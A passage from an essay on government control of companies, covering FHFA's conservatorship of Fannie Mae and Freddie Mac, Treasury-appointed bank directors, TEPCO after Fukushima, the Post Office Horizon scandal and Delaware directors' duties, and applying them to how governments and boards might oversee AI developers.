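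The decision was up to Edward DeMarco, a career official who had been FHFA's acting director since 2009. He had told Congress that reducing every such mortgage to the home's value would cost almost $100 billion. The Treasury's proposal was much narrower, but on July 31 he rejected that too. He preferred forbearance, in which the lender sets aside part of the debt, without interest, until the borrower sells the home or pays off the loan. This can lower the monthly payment as much as a write-down does, but the company is still owed the money. DeMarco also feared that borrowers who could afford their payments would stop paying to qualify for a write-down.

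Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, replied the same day. Drawing on FHFA's own analysis, he said that write-downs could help up to half a million homeowners and save the companies as much as $3.6 billion. He said taxpayers would still be up to $1 billion better off after paying for the subsidies. But he acknowledged that DeMarco alone had the legal authority to decide.

If Geithner's figures were right, the write-downs would have conserved the companies' assets and also helped the public. The outcome depended heavily on how many borrowers would default on purpose, which nobody could know in advance. The statute allowed DeMarco to approve the write-downs, but he chose a more cautious reading of his duty.

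Seventeen days later, DeMarco agreed to the profit sweep, which promised the Treasury nearly all the net worth the companies would ever build up. He had refused to let them forgive debts because he had to conserve their assets. Both decisions can be defended as protecting the taxpayers' money, but in that case the assets he was conserving were largely the Treasury's.

The Treasury had put more money into the companies than anyone else but could not overrule DeMarco, and neither could the boards. President Obama might have been able to remove him, because the Supreme Court later held that the 2008 law had never protected an acting director from dismissal. Instead, Obama nominated Mel Watt, a congressman from North Carolina, in May 2013, and the Senate confirmed him that December. In April 2016 Watt approved a one-time write-down programme for about 33,000 borrowers. The housing market had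 improved by then, which made the decision easier, but the statute had not changed. It had supported both DeMarco's refusal and Watt's limited approval.

### The agency's head takes the chair

*Collins* also gave the President more control over FHFA's director. The 2008 law allowed the President to dismiss a director only for cause, which the Court held was unconstitutional. President Biden replaced the director on the day of the ruling.

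Bill Pulte, President Trump's choice, took office in March 2025. Within days he removed 14 directors from the two companies' boards, appointed several replacements and made himself chairman of both. He became chairman of Fannie Mae on March 17 (Fannie Mae, 2026). Freddie Mac also lost its chief executive that month. Fannie Mae's chief executive left later in the year, and its chief operating officer has been acting chief executive since October 2025.

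Critics objected that one person now held jobs that were supposed to check one another. As regulator, Pulte judges whether the companies are safe and sound. As head of the conservator, he controls the powers that once belonged to their shareholders and directors. As chairman, he leads the boards that oversee their managers. There is also a legal objection, because another part of the 2008 law forbids FHFA's director to hold any office or position in a company the agency regulates.

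The best defence of Pulte's taking the chair is that it gave him very little new authority. FHFA already held every power the directors had, and they answered only to FHFA. Having its head run the meetings also makes it obvious who is responsible. The agency's power to exercise directors' functions might also answer the legal objection, though the statute gives that power to the agency and the ban applies to its head.

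The defence is right about formal authority, but it overlooks what an outside chairman could still do. A chairman with no post at FHFA could question the agency's instructions and put objections on record, even if FHFA could dismiss that person the next day. Under the new arrangement, the chairman can't provide that independent scrutiny because he is also FHFA's director.

Fannie Mae's February 2026 results announcement quoted Pulte under both titles. He described the company's finances as "stronger than ever", with a record net worth of $109 billion, and noted the first fall in annual administrative expenses in four years. He was promoting the results of a company whose soundness he was responsible for judging. Fannie Mae had been profitable for 14 years in a row, so most of the growth in its net worth came before he arrived.

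Fannie Mae's executives also have reason to look to FHFA first. Up to 15 percent of senior executives' target pay for 2025 depended on FHFA's assessment of the company. One criterion was whether they had cooperated with FHFA on plans that suited the conservator's priorities, and the agency changed its expectations during the year. It approved 82 percent of that part of their pay. Another 15 percent depended on individual performance, judged partly against replacement goals that the new board had written in July. The board, which FHFA's head chaired, awarded most senior executives 97 percent of that part.

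In June 2026 Trump also made Pulte acting director of national intelligence. Analysts expected this to further delay the companies' return to private ownership (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). Mortgage industry experts expected it to delay a possible sale of shares too (Volkova, 2026, *Pulte's new intelligence role clouds FHFA agenda*). Trump said the appointment was temporary (National Mortgage News, 2026, *Trump says Pulte will only be temporary intelligence director*).

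### Why the conservatorships have not ended

By the end of 2026 the two conservatorships had lasted 18 years. The 2008 law set no end date. Under the rescue agreement, unless Fannie Mae goes into receivership, neither the company nor FHFA may seek to end its conservatorship without the consent of the Treasury, the shareholder with the most to gain from the arrangement.

The Treasury's claim on Fannie Mae does not shrink when the company does well. The Treasury has paid the company $119.8 billion and received $181.4 billion in dividends, but the dividends did not reduce the Treasury's liquidation preference, which stood at $227 billion at the end of 2025, more than twice the company's net worth. When net worth rose by $3.5 billion in the last quarter of the year, the preference rose by the same amount.

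Before Fannie Mae can sell new common stock to the public, the Treasury must exercise its warrant for 79.9 percent of the company, and the major lawsuits over the conservatorship and the sweep must end. The warrant expires in September 2028. The investor Michael Burry estimated that converting the Treasury's preferred stock in both companies into common stock could dilute existing common shareholders' stakes by at least 90 percent.

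### One loyalty instead of two

Conservatorship resolves the conflict for the individual director, because the law removed directors' duties to shareholders. But conservatorship also took away directors' independence, leaving them as delegates who may advise FHFA and carry out its decisions.

Homeowners, taxpayers and shareholders still want different things, and FHFA's director has to choose among them. Since 2021 the President has been able to dismiss a director whose choice the President disagrees with. Geithner could not persuade DeMarco to allow mortgage write-downs in 2012, but a president who wanted them today could replace the head of the agency.

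Congress would have to write a new law to allow a similar conservatorship of AI companies, but such a law would give a safety-minded government more power than any board seat. The conservator could hold back a profitable but dangerous model, and shareholders could seek damages but probably not a court order to release it. The conservator could also release the model early because the President wanted to beat a foreign competitor. An ordinary director who thought the launch reckless could vote against it and cite a duty to the company, but a director under conservatorship could only warn the conservator, then go along with the launch or leave the board.

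## Do government-appointed directors change what a firm does?

The best evidence that government-appointed directors can change what a firm does comes from small and medium-sized American banks. The Treasury gained the right to appoint directors at many banks but used it at only a few, which let economists compare the two groups. *The carrot and the stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon, Pezone and Thakor, 2024) makes that comparison. Both the public and the shareholders wanted those banks to recover. But at the Japanese utility Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) and Britain's Post Office, government-appointed directors oversaw businesses that had badly harmed people who were not shareholders.

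### The threat of two directors

Under the Capital Purchase Program, a bank that missed one dividend payment to the Treasury could not pay dividends to its ordinary shareholders. After three missed payments, the Treasury monitored the bank more closely. After five, the Treasury could ask to send an observer to board meetings, though a bank could refuse and several did. After six, the Treasury could appoint directors, and most banks could end that right only by paying everything they owed. Treasury officials told the researchers that they had included the clause because it was standard in the industry. The officials had to invent a way of choosing directors when the first banks became eligible.

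The published study followed 572 of the programme's 707 banks from May 2009 to October 2019, counting each bank once per quarter. If bank managers had not minded the prospect of new directors, about as many banks should have had six missed payments as five. Instead, the count was 24 percent lower at six missed payments than at five, but only 3.4 percent lower at five than at four.

The same break appears in whether banks missed their next payment. Among banks that had missed one, two or three payments, the number of missed payments rose by an average of 0.77 to 0.80 in the following quarter, so most of these banks missed the next one too. The average rise was 0.64 for banks that had missed four payments and 0.42 for banks that had missed five, but 0.77 for banks that had missed six.

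The researchers explain this with a simple model of a chief executive who enjoys running the bank without government-appointed directors and loses that benefit for good at the sixth missed payment. Finding the cash for a payment takes effort. Let *e* be the executive's effort, which is also the probability of making the payment, and let effort cost the executive *ke*²/2, where *k* measures how unpleasant it is. Let *V*ₙ be the value of the job to an executive whose bank has missed *n* payments, and let *β* be the weight the executive gives to the next quarter. The best level of effort is then

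*e* = *β*(*V*ₙ − *V*ₙ₊₁)/*k*

The term in brackets is what the executive loses by missing one more payment. This loss grows as the sixth missed payment gets closer, so the executive tries harder. After the sixth, the executive has nothing more to lose and stops trying.

The break is hard to explain any other way. No other rule of the programme took effect at the sixth missed payment. Banks reached their fifth at different times over four years, so a single event in the wider economy could not have stopped them all at five.

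In 2013 the Treasury announced that it would no longer appoint directors. Vincenzo Pezone's summary of *The carrot and the stick* reports that banks with fewer than six missed payments then let their capital ratios fall. A bank's capital absorbs its losses before depositors or other lenders lose money. The threat of new directors therefore seems to have made banks somewhat safer for outsiders, although its purpose was to get the Treasury paid. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the break at five, because banks may have had other reasons to hold less capital as the economy recovered.

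The researchers also looked at what happened after Citigroup's board forced out its chief executive, Vikram Pandit, in October 2012, which they thought might have frightened the heads of other rescued banks. The chairman who told Pandit to go had joined in a reshuffle of the board that accompanied the government's investment, although the Treasury had not formally chosen the new directors. Among banks already eligible for Treasury directors, two bought out the government's stake in the two years before Pandit left, and fifteen did so in the two years after.

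The 2021 version of *The carrot and the stick* estimates an effect of about 5.4 extra exits per quarter. Only 1.6 of that came from more exits among eligible banks. The other 3.8 came from fewer exits among ineligible banks, partly because fewer of them were left. Fear of Pandit's fate may have had some influence, but the estimate greatly exaggerates it.

### What the directors did after they arrived

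The Treasury appointed directors to 16 of the 162 banks that became eligible. The first appointments came in July 2011. One of the banks was First Banks of Clayton, Missouri, which owed more than $32 million in unpaid dividends and interest on a $295 million investment, according to American Banker's *Treasury Punishes Two Banks for Late Dividend Payments*. The Treasury made 26 appointments, and two men each served at two banks. Four of the banks got a director who had worked for the Treasury, the Federal Reserve or another bank regulator. The researchers found only one appointee who had previously worked with the bank's chief executive. Ten of the 19 appointees whose committee work they could trace sat on the audit committee, which checks the accounts.

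To measure the directors' effect, the researchers tried to match each bank with up to four others in the programme that were similar in size, capital and lending, and in whether they were listed on a stock exchange. Only 12 of the 16 banks had a close enough match. The researchers then used difference-in-differences, comparing how the two groups changed between the four years before an appointment and the four years after it. The table gives the results from the 2021 version and from a stricter test in the published study's online appendix, which used only banks that had also missed six payments.

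| Change relative to similar banks | Compared with banks in the programme | Compared with eligible banks only |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans, as a share of all loans | Down 3.4 points | Down 4.6 points |
| Annual profit, as a share of assets | Up 1.1 points | Up 1.0 points |
| Annual profit, as a share of shareholders' equity | Up 14 points | Up 12 points |
| Capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | No clear change | No clear change |
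| Signs of manipulated earnings | Clear fall | Fall too uncertain to count |

Chief executives' pay fell by about a quarter compared with pay at similar banks, even though profits rose. After allowing for the higher profits, the drop was closer to a third. Chief executives were no more likely than before to lose their jobs.

These effects are large, but how the Treasury chose the banks could explain part of them. It mostly picked larger banks, and its guidance told it to consider whether new directors could make a contribution. It may therefore have favored banks with fixable problems, which might have recovered without new directors. The banks it picked were also losing money at the start, while the matched banks were making a small profit. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only 12 banks in one group, even a fairly large difference might not be.

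The two groups of banks had been moving in parallel before the appointments. The improvement remained when the researchers also matched banks on the previous year's performance, which makes it less likely that they mistook a natural rebound for the directors' work. But they had no event that put directors on some boards by chance, so they could not separate the directors' influence from the Treasury's judgment about where to send them.

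*The carrot and the stick* became more cautious about cause and effect over time. An early abstract from 2021 claimed that government directors improve a bank's profitability and reduce its risk. The November 2021 version claimed that the appointments "led to" better performance, while the published version said they "were associated with" it. Pezone admits in a summary that the researchers could not make a definitive causal claim, but argues that the directors are unlikely to have destroyed value. The evidence supports that modest conclusion well, and it counts against the fear that government appointees would be meddling bureaucrats.

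Shareholders seem to have welcomed the Treasury directors. After the first appointments, the shares of other banks that had missed payments rose by about 3 percent compared with banks that had missed none, according to the appendix to *The carrot and the stick*. Banks could drop their Treasury directors when they left the programme, but 16 of the 26 directors were still on the board at least a year later. Three left early, and the banks of the other seven merged or went bankrupt. So it was probably the managers who disliked these directors, since they faced more scrutiny and lower pay.

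The study also comes close to testing whose interests the directors served. Its reasoning is that directors acting for the government might make a bank lend more cautiously and hold more capital, even if it earned less, while directors who simply improved the bank's management would raise its profits. Bad loans fell, profits rose and capital barely changed, which fits better management more closely than government influence. The estimates are too rough to rule out an increase in capital of 1.5 percentage points. But there is no sign that shareholders gave up profit for the public's safety, and the Treasury had not asked for that.

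### Tokyo Electric Power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The company could not pay for the compensation and clean-up on its own. In July 2012 a public fund that Japan had created after the accident put in ¥1 trillion in return for preferred stock. This gave the fund just over half the votes and the option to raise that to more than two-thirds.

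The rescue changed TEPCO's board more than the American rescue had changed GM's. Outside directors became a majority. The new chairman, Kazuhiko Shimokobe, was a lawyer who had led the public fund's steering committee. Takashi Shimada, an economy ministry official, also joined the board, which the American principles of 2009 would have barred because he was a government employee.

TEPCO's board also had more expert help with safety than GM's. In September 2012 the company set up a Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee to advise the directors. Its chairman was Dale Klein, a former head of the American nuclear regulator, and most of its members came from outside the company. A month later TEPCO's reform team, which the committee oversaw, admitted that the company could have prepared better for a tsunami. TEPCO had feared that new safety measures would alarm the public and encourage lawsuits.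 The company's own investigation had defended its preparations as recently as that June.

The admission suggests that the new leadership had made the company more honest about its past, but TEPCO was still slow to reveal new problems. In July 2013 it acknowledged that contaminated water from Fukushima was reaching the sea, weeks after outsiders began to suspect it. Klein publicly rebuked the company's president but could not do much more, because the committee only advised the board and had no authority over the plant.

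### The security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO's best hope of making money was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, which the tsunami had not touched because it is on the other side of Japan. In December 2017 the Nuclear Regulation Authority gave TEPCO permission to restart two of the plant's seven reactors, Units 6 and 7, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*. The regulator had first made TEPCO promise not to put profit ahead of safety, and the company later wrote the promise into the plant's operating rules. The promise was close to a safety priority, but the regulator had required it, not the state's directors.

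In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to get into the plant's control room. The regulator's staff heard about it within days, but its commissioners did not learn of it until January 2021. Inspectors then found that equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order at several places, and that TEPCO's substitutes were inadequate. In April 2021 the regulator banned the company from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented a restart. It lifted the ban in December 2023.

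TEPCO's own review blamed a weak sense of the threat, a poor grasp of conditions at the plant and an organisation that was bad at correcting itself. Much of this could have described GM during the years of the ignition switch. The state had controlled TEPCO for eight years when the control-room incident happened, and the company had a reform plan, foreign advisers and a board with outside directors. But it had no chairman. The previous one had retired in June 2020, and TEPCO did not fill the post for a year.

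State control did not necessarily make TEPCO's plant less safe. Chubu Electric, a utility without a controlling government shareholder, falsified data about earthquake risks at its Hamaoka plant. In July 2026 the regulator announced that Chubu had also tried to cover up evidence after the investigation began. Its president and chairman resigned in September, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). TEPCO's failures look less deliberate. The comparison suggests that such problems are common in the industry and that the state's directors did not fix them at TEPCO.

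Better security would also have been good for TEPCO's shareholders. The company expected each restarted reactor to add roughly ¥100 billion to its annual profit, so a ban of more than two and a half years cost far more than new detectors and guards would have. As with GM's ignition switch, a director who cared only about profit should have wanted the problem fixed, and the failure again came from a lack of knowledge and attention.

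### A public owner that needed a higher share price

The conflict over how soon to restart the reactors was sharper. The government planned to recover the cost of decontaminating the land around Fukushima by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit. In 2016 it estimated that cost at about ¥4 trillion. To raise that much, it would have to sell the shares for around ¥1,500 each, but they have traded at less than half that price for most of the years since. Restarting the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant was the most obvious way to raise the share price.

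The Treasury also wanted a good price for its GM shares. In Japan, though, the proceeds had a public purpose, and the people who stood to benefit included the victims of the previous nuclear accident. An official with no interest in profit for its own sake could therefore push for an early restart out of concern for Fukushima. As a shareholder, the state had to balance paying for the last disaster against preventing the next, and both were public aims.

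Directors could not easily settle that conflict in favour of caution, because the government that appointed them wanted the plant running. In March 2024, three months after the ban ended, the economy minister asked the governor of Niigata, the plant's prefecture, to accept a restart. The regulator and the prefecture, neither of which owned TEPCO shares, caused the delays. The regulator imposed the ban, and the prefecture withheld its consent until the governor approved the restart in November 2025 and the assembly endorsed his decision in December (Bloomberg, *Japan's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Gets Formal Restart Approval*, 2025).

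Japan separated the owner from the regulator more firmly than the United States did at GM. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which began work in September 2012, is an independent commission that ministers cannot instruct. If it had answered to the economy ministry, that ministry would have had to choose between protecting its investment and imposing a ban.

Unit 6 restarted on January 21, 2026, the first restart of a TEPCO reactor since the disaster. An alarm had failed in a test before the restart, and the company shut the reactor down again soon afterwards. Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Start Commercial Operations of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor* (2026) gave April 16 as the earliest date for commercial operation, about 50 days late after two postponements. TEPCO put caution ahead of its schedule here, but it was under the regulator's inspections and could not have ignored the fault.

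Unit 7 will take much longer to restart because a backup facility required by the regulator is not finished. The facility is meant to keep the reactor under control after a terrorist attack, such as a deliberate aircraft crash. TEPCO had aimed to restart the reactor in August 2029, but builders found a problem with concrete in September 2026. The contractor thinks that the restart could be delayed by more than a year, according to UA.News' *TEPCO delays reactor restart at world's largest nuclear plant*.

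### Who may own TEPCO next

The public fund still controls TEPCO, but the government wants private investors to put money into the company. In January 2026 the government approved a turnaround plan with ¥3.1 trillion of cost cuts over ten years, about ¥200 billion of asset sales within three years and a search for outside partners, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Cut 3.1-T.-Yen Costs over 10 Yrs under New Biz Plan* (2026). Cuts on that scale would test any board's commitment to safety, because security and maintenance cost money every year and their benefits are hard to see.

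The economy ministry is leading TEPCO's reconstruction, and the possible investors include SoftBank, KKR and Blackstone, the Japanese magazine FACTA (2026) reported. Keisuke Yokoo became TEPCO's chairman in June and promised to fulfil the company's responsibility to Fukushima. FACTA doubted that his record justified the appointment.

In December 2026 Nikkei reported that TEPCO planned to move its non-nuclear businesses into a new holding company, majority-owned by outside investors, and keep the nuclear business in the existing company. TEPCO replied that it had made no decision about outside partners, and its shares rose by as much as 4.6 percent on the report, according to Reuters. TEPCO was also considering giving the government a golden share, which lets its holder block certain decisions however few votes it otherwise has, according to *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in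 Nonnuclear Biz* (2026). The same article put the annual cost of Fukushima at about ¥500 billion.

The new investors would not own the reactors, so they would have little reason to resist spending on reactor safety. They would have good reason, though, to oppose sending their business's profits to Fukushima. A golden share would protect the government only on the decisions it covered.

The payments for Fukushima are the clearest case of TEPCO putting outsiders before shareholders. The company has paid its ordinary shareholders no dividend since the accident, while continuing to pay for compensation and decommissioning. This did not depend on directors having a particular sense of duty, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable without limit for the damage it causes, and TEPCO can get the public fund's help only under a business plan that the government has approved. A director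 who votes for the payments is therefore keeping the company within the law.

### The government's director at the Post Office

Unlike the other companies, the Post Office was not rescued. The British government was its only shareholder throughout the period discussed here. The case therefore shows how a government-appointed director behaves when there are no minority shareholders whose interests could conflict with the government's.

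From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, in its branches. Independent shopkeepers called sub-postmasters run most of those branches. Horizon wrongly showed money missing from many accounts. The Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters, made many of them repay money they had never taken, and prosecuted hundreds for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, some of them brought by other authorities. The public inquiry under Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It described the harm to the victims, including at least 13 suicides that may have been connected with the scandal, and criticised the compensation schemes. It left the conduct of the board and the government to a later volume, so the evidence about the government's director comes from witnesses and documents.

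In 2012 the Post Office separated from Royal Mail, the letters business, and the government placed an official from the Shareholder Executive on the new board. The Shareholder Executive managed the state's companies and later became part of UK Government Investments. Susannah Storey held the post first, followed by Richard Callard in 2014 and Tom Cooper in 2018. They had the same legal duties as other directors, but also connected the company with the officials who advised ministers. Directors whom the US Treasury chose for American banks had no such reporting line.

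Most of the prosecutions had taken place by then, but the truth about them had not come out. In July 2013 Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm the Post Office had hired, reported two defects in Horizon that had affected 76 branches. The same month Simon Clarke, a barrister, advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of, which put past convictions in doubt. The board knew about Second Sight's report, but the government's directors told the inquiry that they had not seen Clarke's advice at the time.

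This was a worse failure of attention than GM's. Nobody had told GM's directors about the ignition switch before 2014, but the Post Office's directors had a written warning from Second Sight, the investigators the company had chosen. In 2014 Callard, the government's director, sat on a small board committee that discussed ending Second Sight's role and closing the mediation scheme for sub-postmasters. The Post Office dismissed Second Sight in 2015. Callard could have told ministers that the company was about to dismiss its independent investigators and asked them to intervene, but ministers continued to treat Horizon as a matter for the company.

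The government had a reason to prefer the company's claim that Horizon was reliable. It was subsidising the Post Office and wanted it to become commercially independent. Admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have threatened that plan and exposed the state to compensation claims, which have since cost more than £1 billion. In the short run, telling the truth would have protected outsiders at the expense of the government, the only shareholder. A director whose priority was safety would have argued for telling the truth anyway, and no private investor could have sued.

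In March 2019 the High Court ruled against the Post Office in the first of two main judgments in a case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters. The board decided to ask the judge to step down for bias, but the attempt failed. Cooper took no part in the decision, on the advice of government lawyers, because his involvement would have looked like a government attack on a judge. Their concern was reasonable, but it meant that the government's director was absent when the board made one of its most aggressive choices, and that neither the company's directors nor ministers had to defend the decision as the government's own.

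### What the cases can establish

The Post Office shows that a public owner with a seat on the board can fail to protect the public even when it has no private shareholders to satisfy. The government's only director was an official who had access to ministers and faced no legal conflict with other investors. This was not enough while managers controlled the information and the government had an interest in believing them.

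The TEPCO and Post Office cases probably show government-appointed directors at their worst, so they don't prove that such directors are useless. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, but not when a director quietly persuades colleagues to repair something. The bank study is less prone to this bias because it covers every appointment in the programme, but it includes too few banks to establish what caused the improvement.

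The directors also had different instructions. The bank directors were to serve their banks, GM's were to make it profitable, and the Post Office's official was to look after the state's investment. TEPCO came closest to having a safety mandate, but the government also wanted its reactors back in service. No case combined directors who held a majority of the votes, clear instructions to put safety first, and an owner willing to lose money for it, so we cannot learn from these cases how such a board would behave.

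The bank programme suggests how a government might use the threat of appointing directors without relying on the directors' consciences. Managers worked hardest to avoid new directors when they knew exactly what would trigger the appointments. A rescue agreement with an AI developer could set a similar trigger, such as a failure to fix a dangerous flaw within 90 days of an outside tester reporting it. A bank can't hide a missed dividend from the Treasury, which is expecting the payment, but an AI developer can hide a flaw or dispute that it is dangerous. The threat would therefore only work if someone outside the company could find the flaw and had the authority to start the 90-day period.

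## When may a director put safety ahead of shareholders' returns?

An early recall would have saved GM money, so its directors never had to choose between shareholders' returns and drivers' safety. A director of an AI developer could easily face that choice. Delaware law leaves such a director some freedom to choose safety, mainly because judges are reluctant to second-guess boards, but it rarely requires the director to do so.

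### What the business judgment rule protects

Under the business judgment rule, an informed board without a conflict of interest can spend $100 million on extra testing without having to prove that the money will come back. It can reason that accidents drive away customers and attract regulators, and a judge will not check its calculations. Delaware Code's *Powers* also lets a corporation give money "for the public welfare" and do business that the board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority".

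Those provisions cover what a company may do. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) addressed whom its directors serve, in a suit against the directors of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. James McRitchie, a shareholder, argued that Meta's public shareholders are mostly funds invested across the whole economy, which lose when Meta profits by harming everyone else. He said the directors therefore owed it to these shareholders not to profit that way. He relied on press reports of internal research that linked Instagram to worse body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. According to the reports, Meta took no action because young users were vital to its revenue. Meta's board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety. McRitchie replied that Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

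Laster dismissed the suit even though, at that stage, he had to assume that the facts McRitchie alleged were true. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company and must try to raise its value over the long term. They can consider society because a company that becomes a "pariah" will not create lasting value. But if harming outsiders does raise the company's long-term value, shareholders cannot sue the directors merely for allowing that harm.

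The law professor Jeffrey Gordon thought directors could choose to avoid the harm anyway, at the shareholders' expense. In *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), he agreed that courts should not force boards to reduce the damage they do to others, but found Laster's language too narrow. He pointed out that boards already run companies to suit investors with other holdings, and judges let them. If a board decides to avoid harming outsiders, the business judgment rule protects it, and shareholders who object can vote the directors out.

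Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Laster quotes, took the stricter view that other people's interests count only as a means to shareholders' welfare. Directors can usually find an honest business reason for caution, so it matters which view is right only when they cannot.

On either view, directors may not break the law for profit. If a statute forbids releasing a model before an outside test, they must wait for the test, whatever the delay costs.

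### The limit in eBay v. Newmark

Few directors admit to putting shareholders second, but those of craigslist, a classified advertising website, came close. eBay bought 28.4 percent of the company in 2004. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest and had little interest in making more money from the business. In 2008, after eBay had begun to compete with craigslist, the two men used their control of the board to defend against eBay. They staggered the directors' elections so that eBay could no longer elect a director by itself, issued new shares on terms that disadvantaged eBay, and adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", that would penalise eBay for buying more shares.

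In 2010 the Court of Chancery let the staggered elections stand and cancelled the other two measures, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. In the opinion, published by Delaware Courts, the judge applied a stricter test to the poison pill than the business judgment rule, because directors can use such pills to entrench themselves. Newmark and Buckmaster had to name a proper corporate objective and show that the pill was a reasonable way to pursue it. They said they were protecting craigslist's culture. The judge answered that directors of a for-profit company cannot use a pill to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization", as quoted in Skadden's *The eBay Decision* (2010).

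Boatright (2017), in *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark*, argued that the result reflected unusual features of the case that craigslist could have avoided. That seems right, because the two owners had aimed a takeover defence at one particular shareholder, and nobody had asked the judge to make craigslist charge more for its advertisements. If they had just kept running a cheap website, they would probably have been safe.

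A government-appointed director still takes a legal risk by openly putting the public ahead of shareholders. Suppose the director tells the board that a delay will permanently cost shareholders money but that the public needs it. The minutes of that meeting would be the best evidence in any suit against the board. A colleague who votes for the same delay because they sincerely believe it protects the company's reputation has little to fear. The rule therefore gives directors an incentive to describe public reasons as business reasons, which makes it harder to learn afterwards why a board acted.

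### Selling the company

Directors of an ordinary company have much less freedom to put safety first when they sell control of it. Under the *Revlon* decision of 1986, they must seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders, and judges examine the sale process more closely. For example, if one bidder offers $40 billion for an AI developer and would keep its safety team, and another offers $44 billion and would close the team, the board must take the higher offer, provided the two are otherwise alike.

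A rescue can be a sale of control. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* (2026), two lenders agreed to fund a struggling company on terms that would raise their ownership from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Neither side disputed that this would have triggered *Revlon* at an ordinary company (Greco and Guarnera 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The government took a similar stake in AIG, 79.9 percent. Directors who negotiate a rescue on that scale would have to get the best terms they could for the existing shareholders, and a safety condition that lowered the price would count against a government's offer if there were a rival offer. AIG's directors had no rival offer, and an AI developer's directors might not have one either.

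### What the oversight duty requires

The shareholders who sued GM's directors lost because the board had some system for learning about risks, however poor. In two later cases, both involving products that killed people, the courts ruled for the shareholders.

In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell led to widespread recalls and was linked to three deaths, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors*. Managers had received test reports of contamination at some plants, but the minutes of board meetings recorded no discussion of them. The directors argued that federal and state inspectors already watched the company closely. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court rejected that defence and let the suit against them proceed. The court reasoned that food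 safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that following regulations did not show that the board was monitoring food safety. It left the design of a monitoring system to the directors but required them to "try" to set one up, as quoted in the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*.

The Boeing case followed the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019. In September 2021 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the oversight claims against Boeing's directors but dismissed those against its officers (Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The directors then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

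Neither case made the duty much broader, and directors are still liable only for bad faith. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) says *Marchand* was not a "sea change". GM's directors might well win again today, because they had a risk committee with a list of top risks, which is more evidence of oversight than Blue Bell's shareholders could find at their company.

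More importantly, the duty requires directors to monitor risks but not to give up returns to reduce them. If Blue Bell's board had discussed the contamination reports every month and honestly concluded that the managers were dealing with them, the shareholders would have had a much weaker case, even if the board had been wrong. Similarly, an AI company's board could lawfully release a new model after hearing that it has a small chance of causing a catastrophe and discussing the risk for a day.

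The duty also exists for the company's benefit. According to CaseBriefsCo's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Boeing's shareholders complained that the directors had failed to oversee safety as needed "to protect enterprise and stockholder value". They sued on Boeing's behalf, so the settlement was meant to compensate Boeing, not the passengers' families.

Still, the oversight duty is the strongest legal argument a safety-minded director has. Safety is surely mission critical at a company whose product could cause a disaster. A government-appointed director who asks for a safety committee, regular reports from testers and a rule that serious findings go straight to the board is asking colleagues to do what the law already expects of them. Reports cost little compared with a delayed release. Once a warning is in the minutes, directors who consciously ignore it risk paying damages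 that the company's charter cannot protect them from.

### How a public benefit corporation changes the test

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies both take this form. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that have listed their shares or plan to do so soon.

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. A public benefit can be a "reduction of negative effects", so a safer product qualifies. A director may therefore vote to put safety first while believing that shareholders will lose by it, and may record that belief in the minutes, which would be legally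 risky at an ordinary company.

Section 365(b) protects the decision if the director is informed and disinterested, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under section 365(c), failing to balance the interests properly is not bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. The usual charter protection against damages therefore still applies.

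The first written court ruling on these duties came on July 29, 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a struggling public benefit corporation that lends to students. Early in 2025 it was about to breach the minimum-cash requirement in its loan agreements. One of the two lenders that offered new money already had two directors on the board, so the board left the negotiations to a committee of independent directors. The committee hired its own advisers, looked for other offers and accepted the lenders' terms. Other shareholders sued, claiming that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal.

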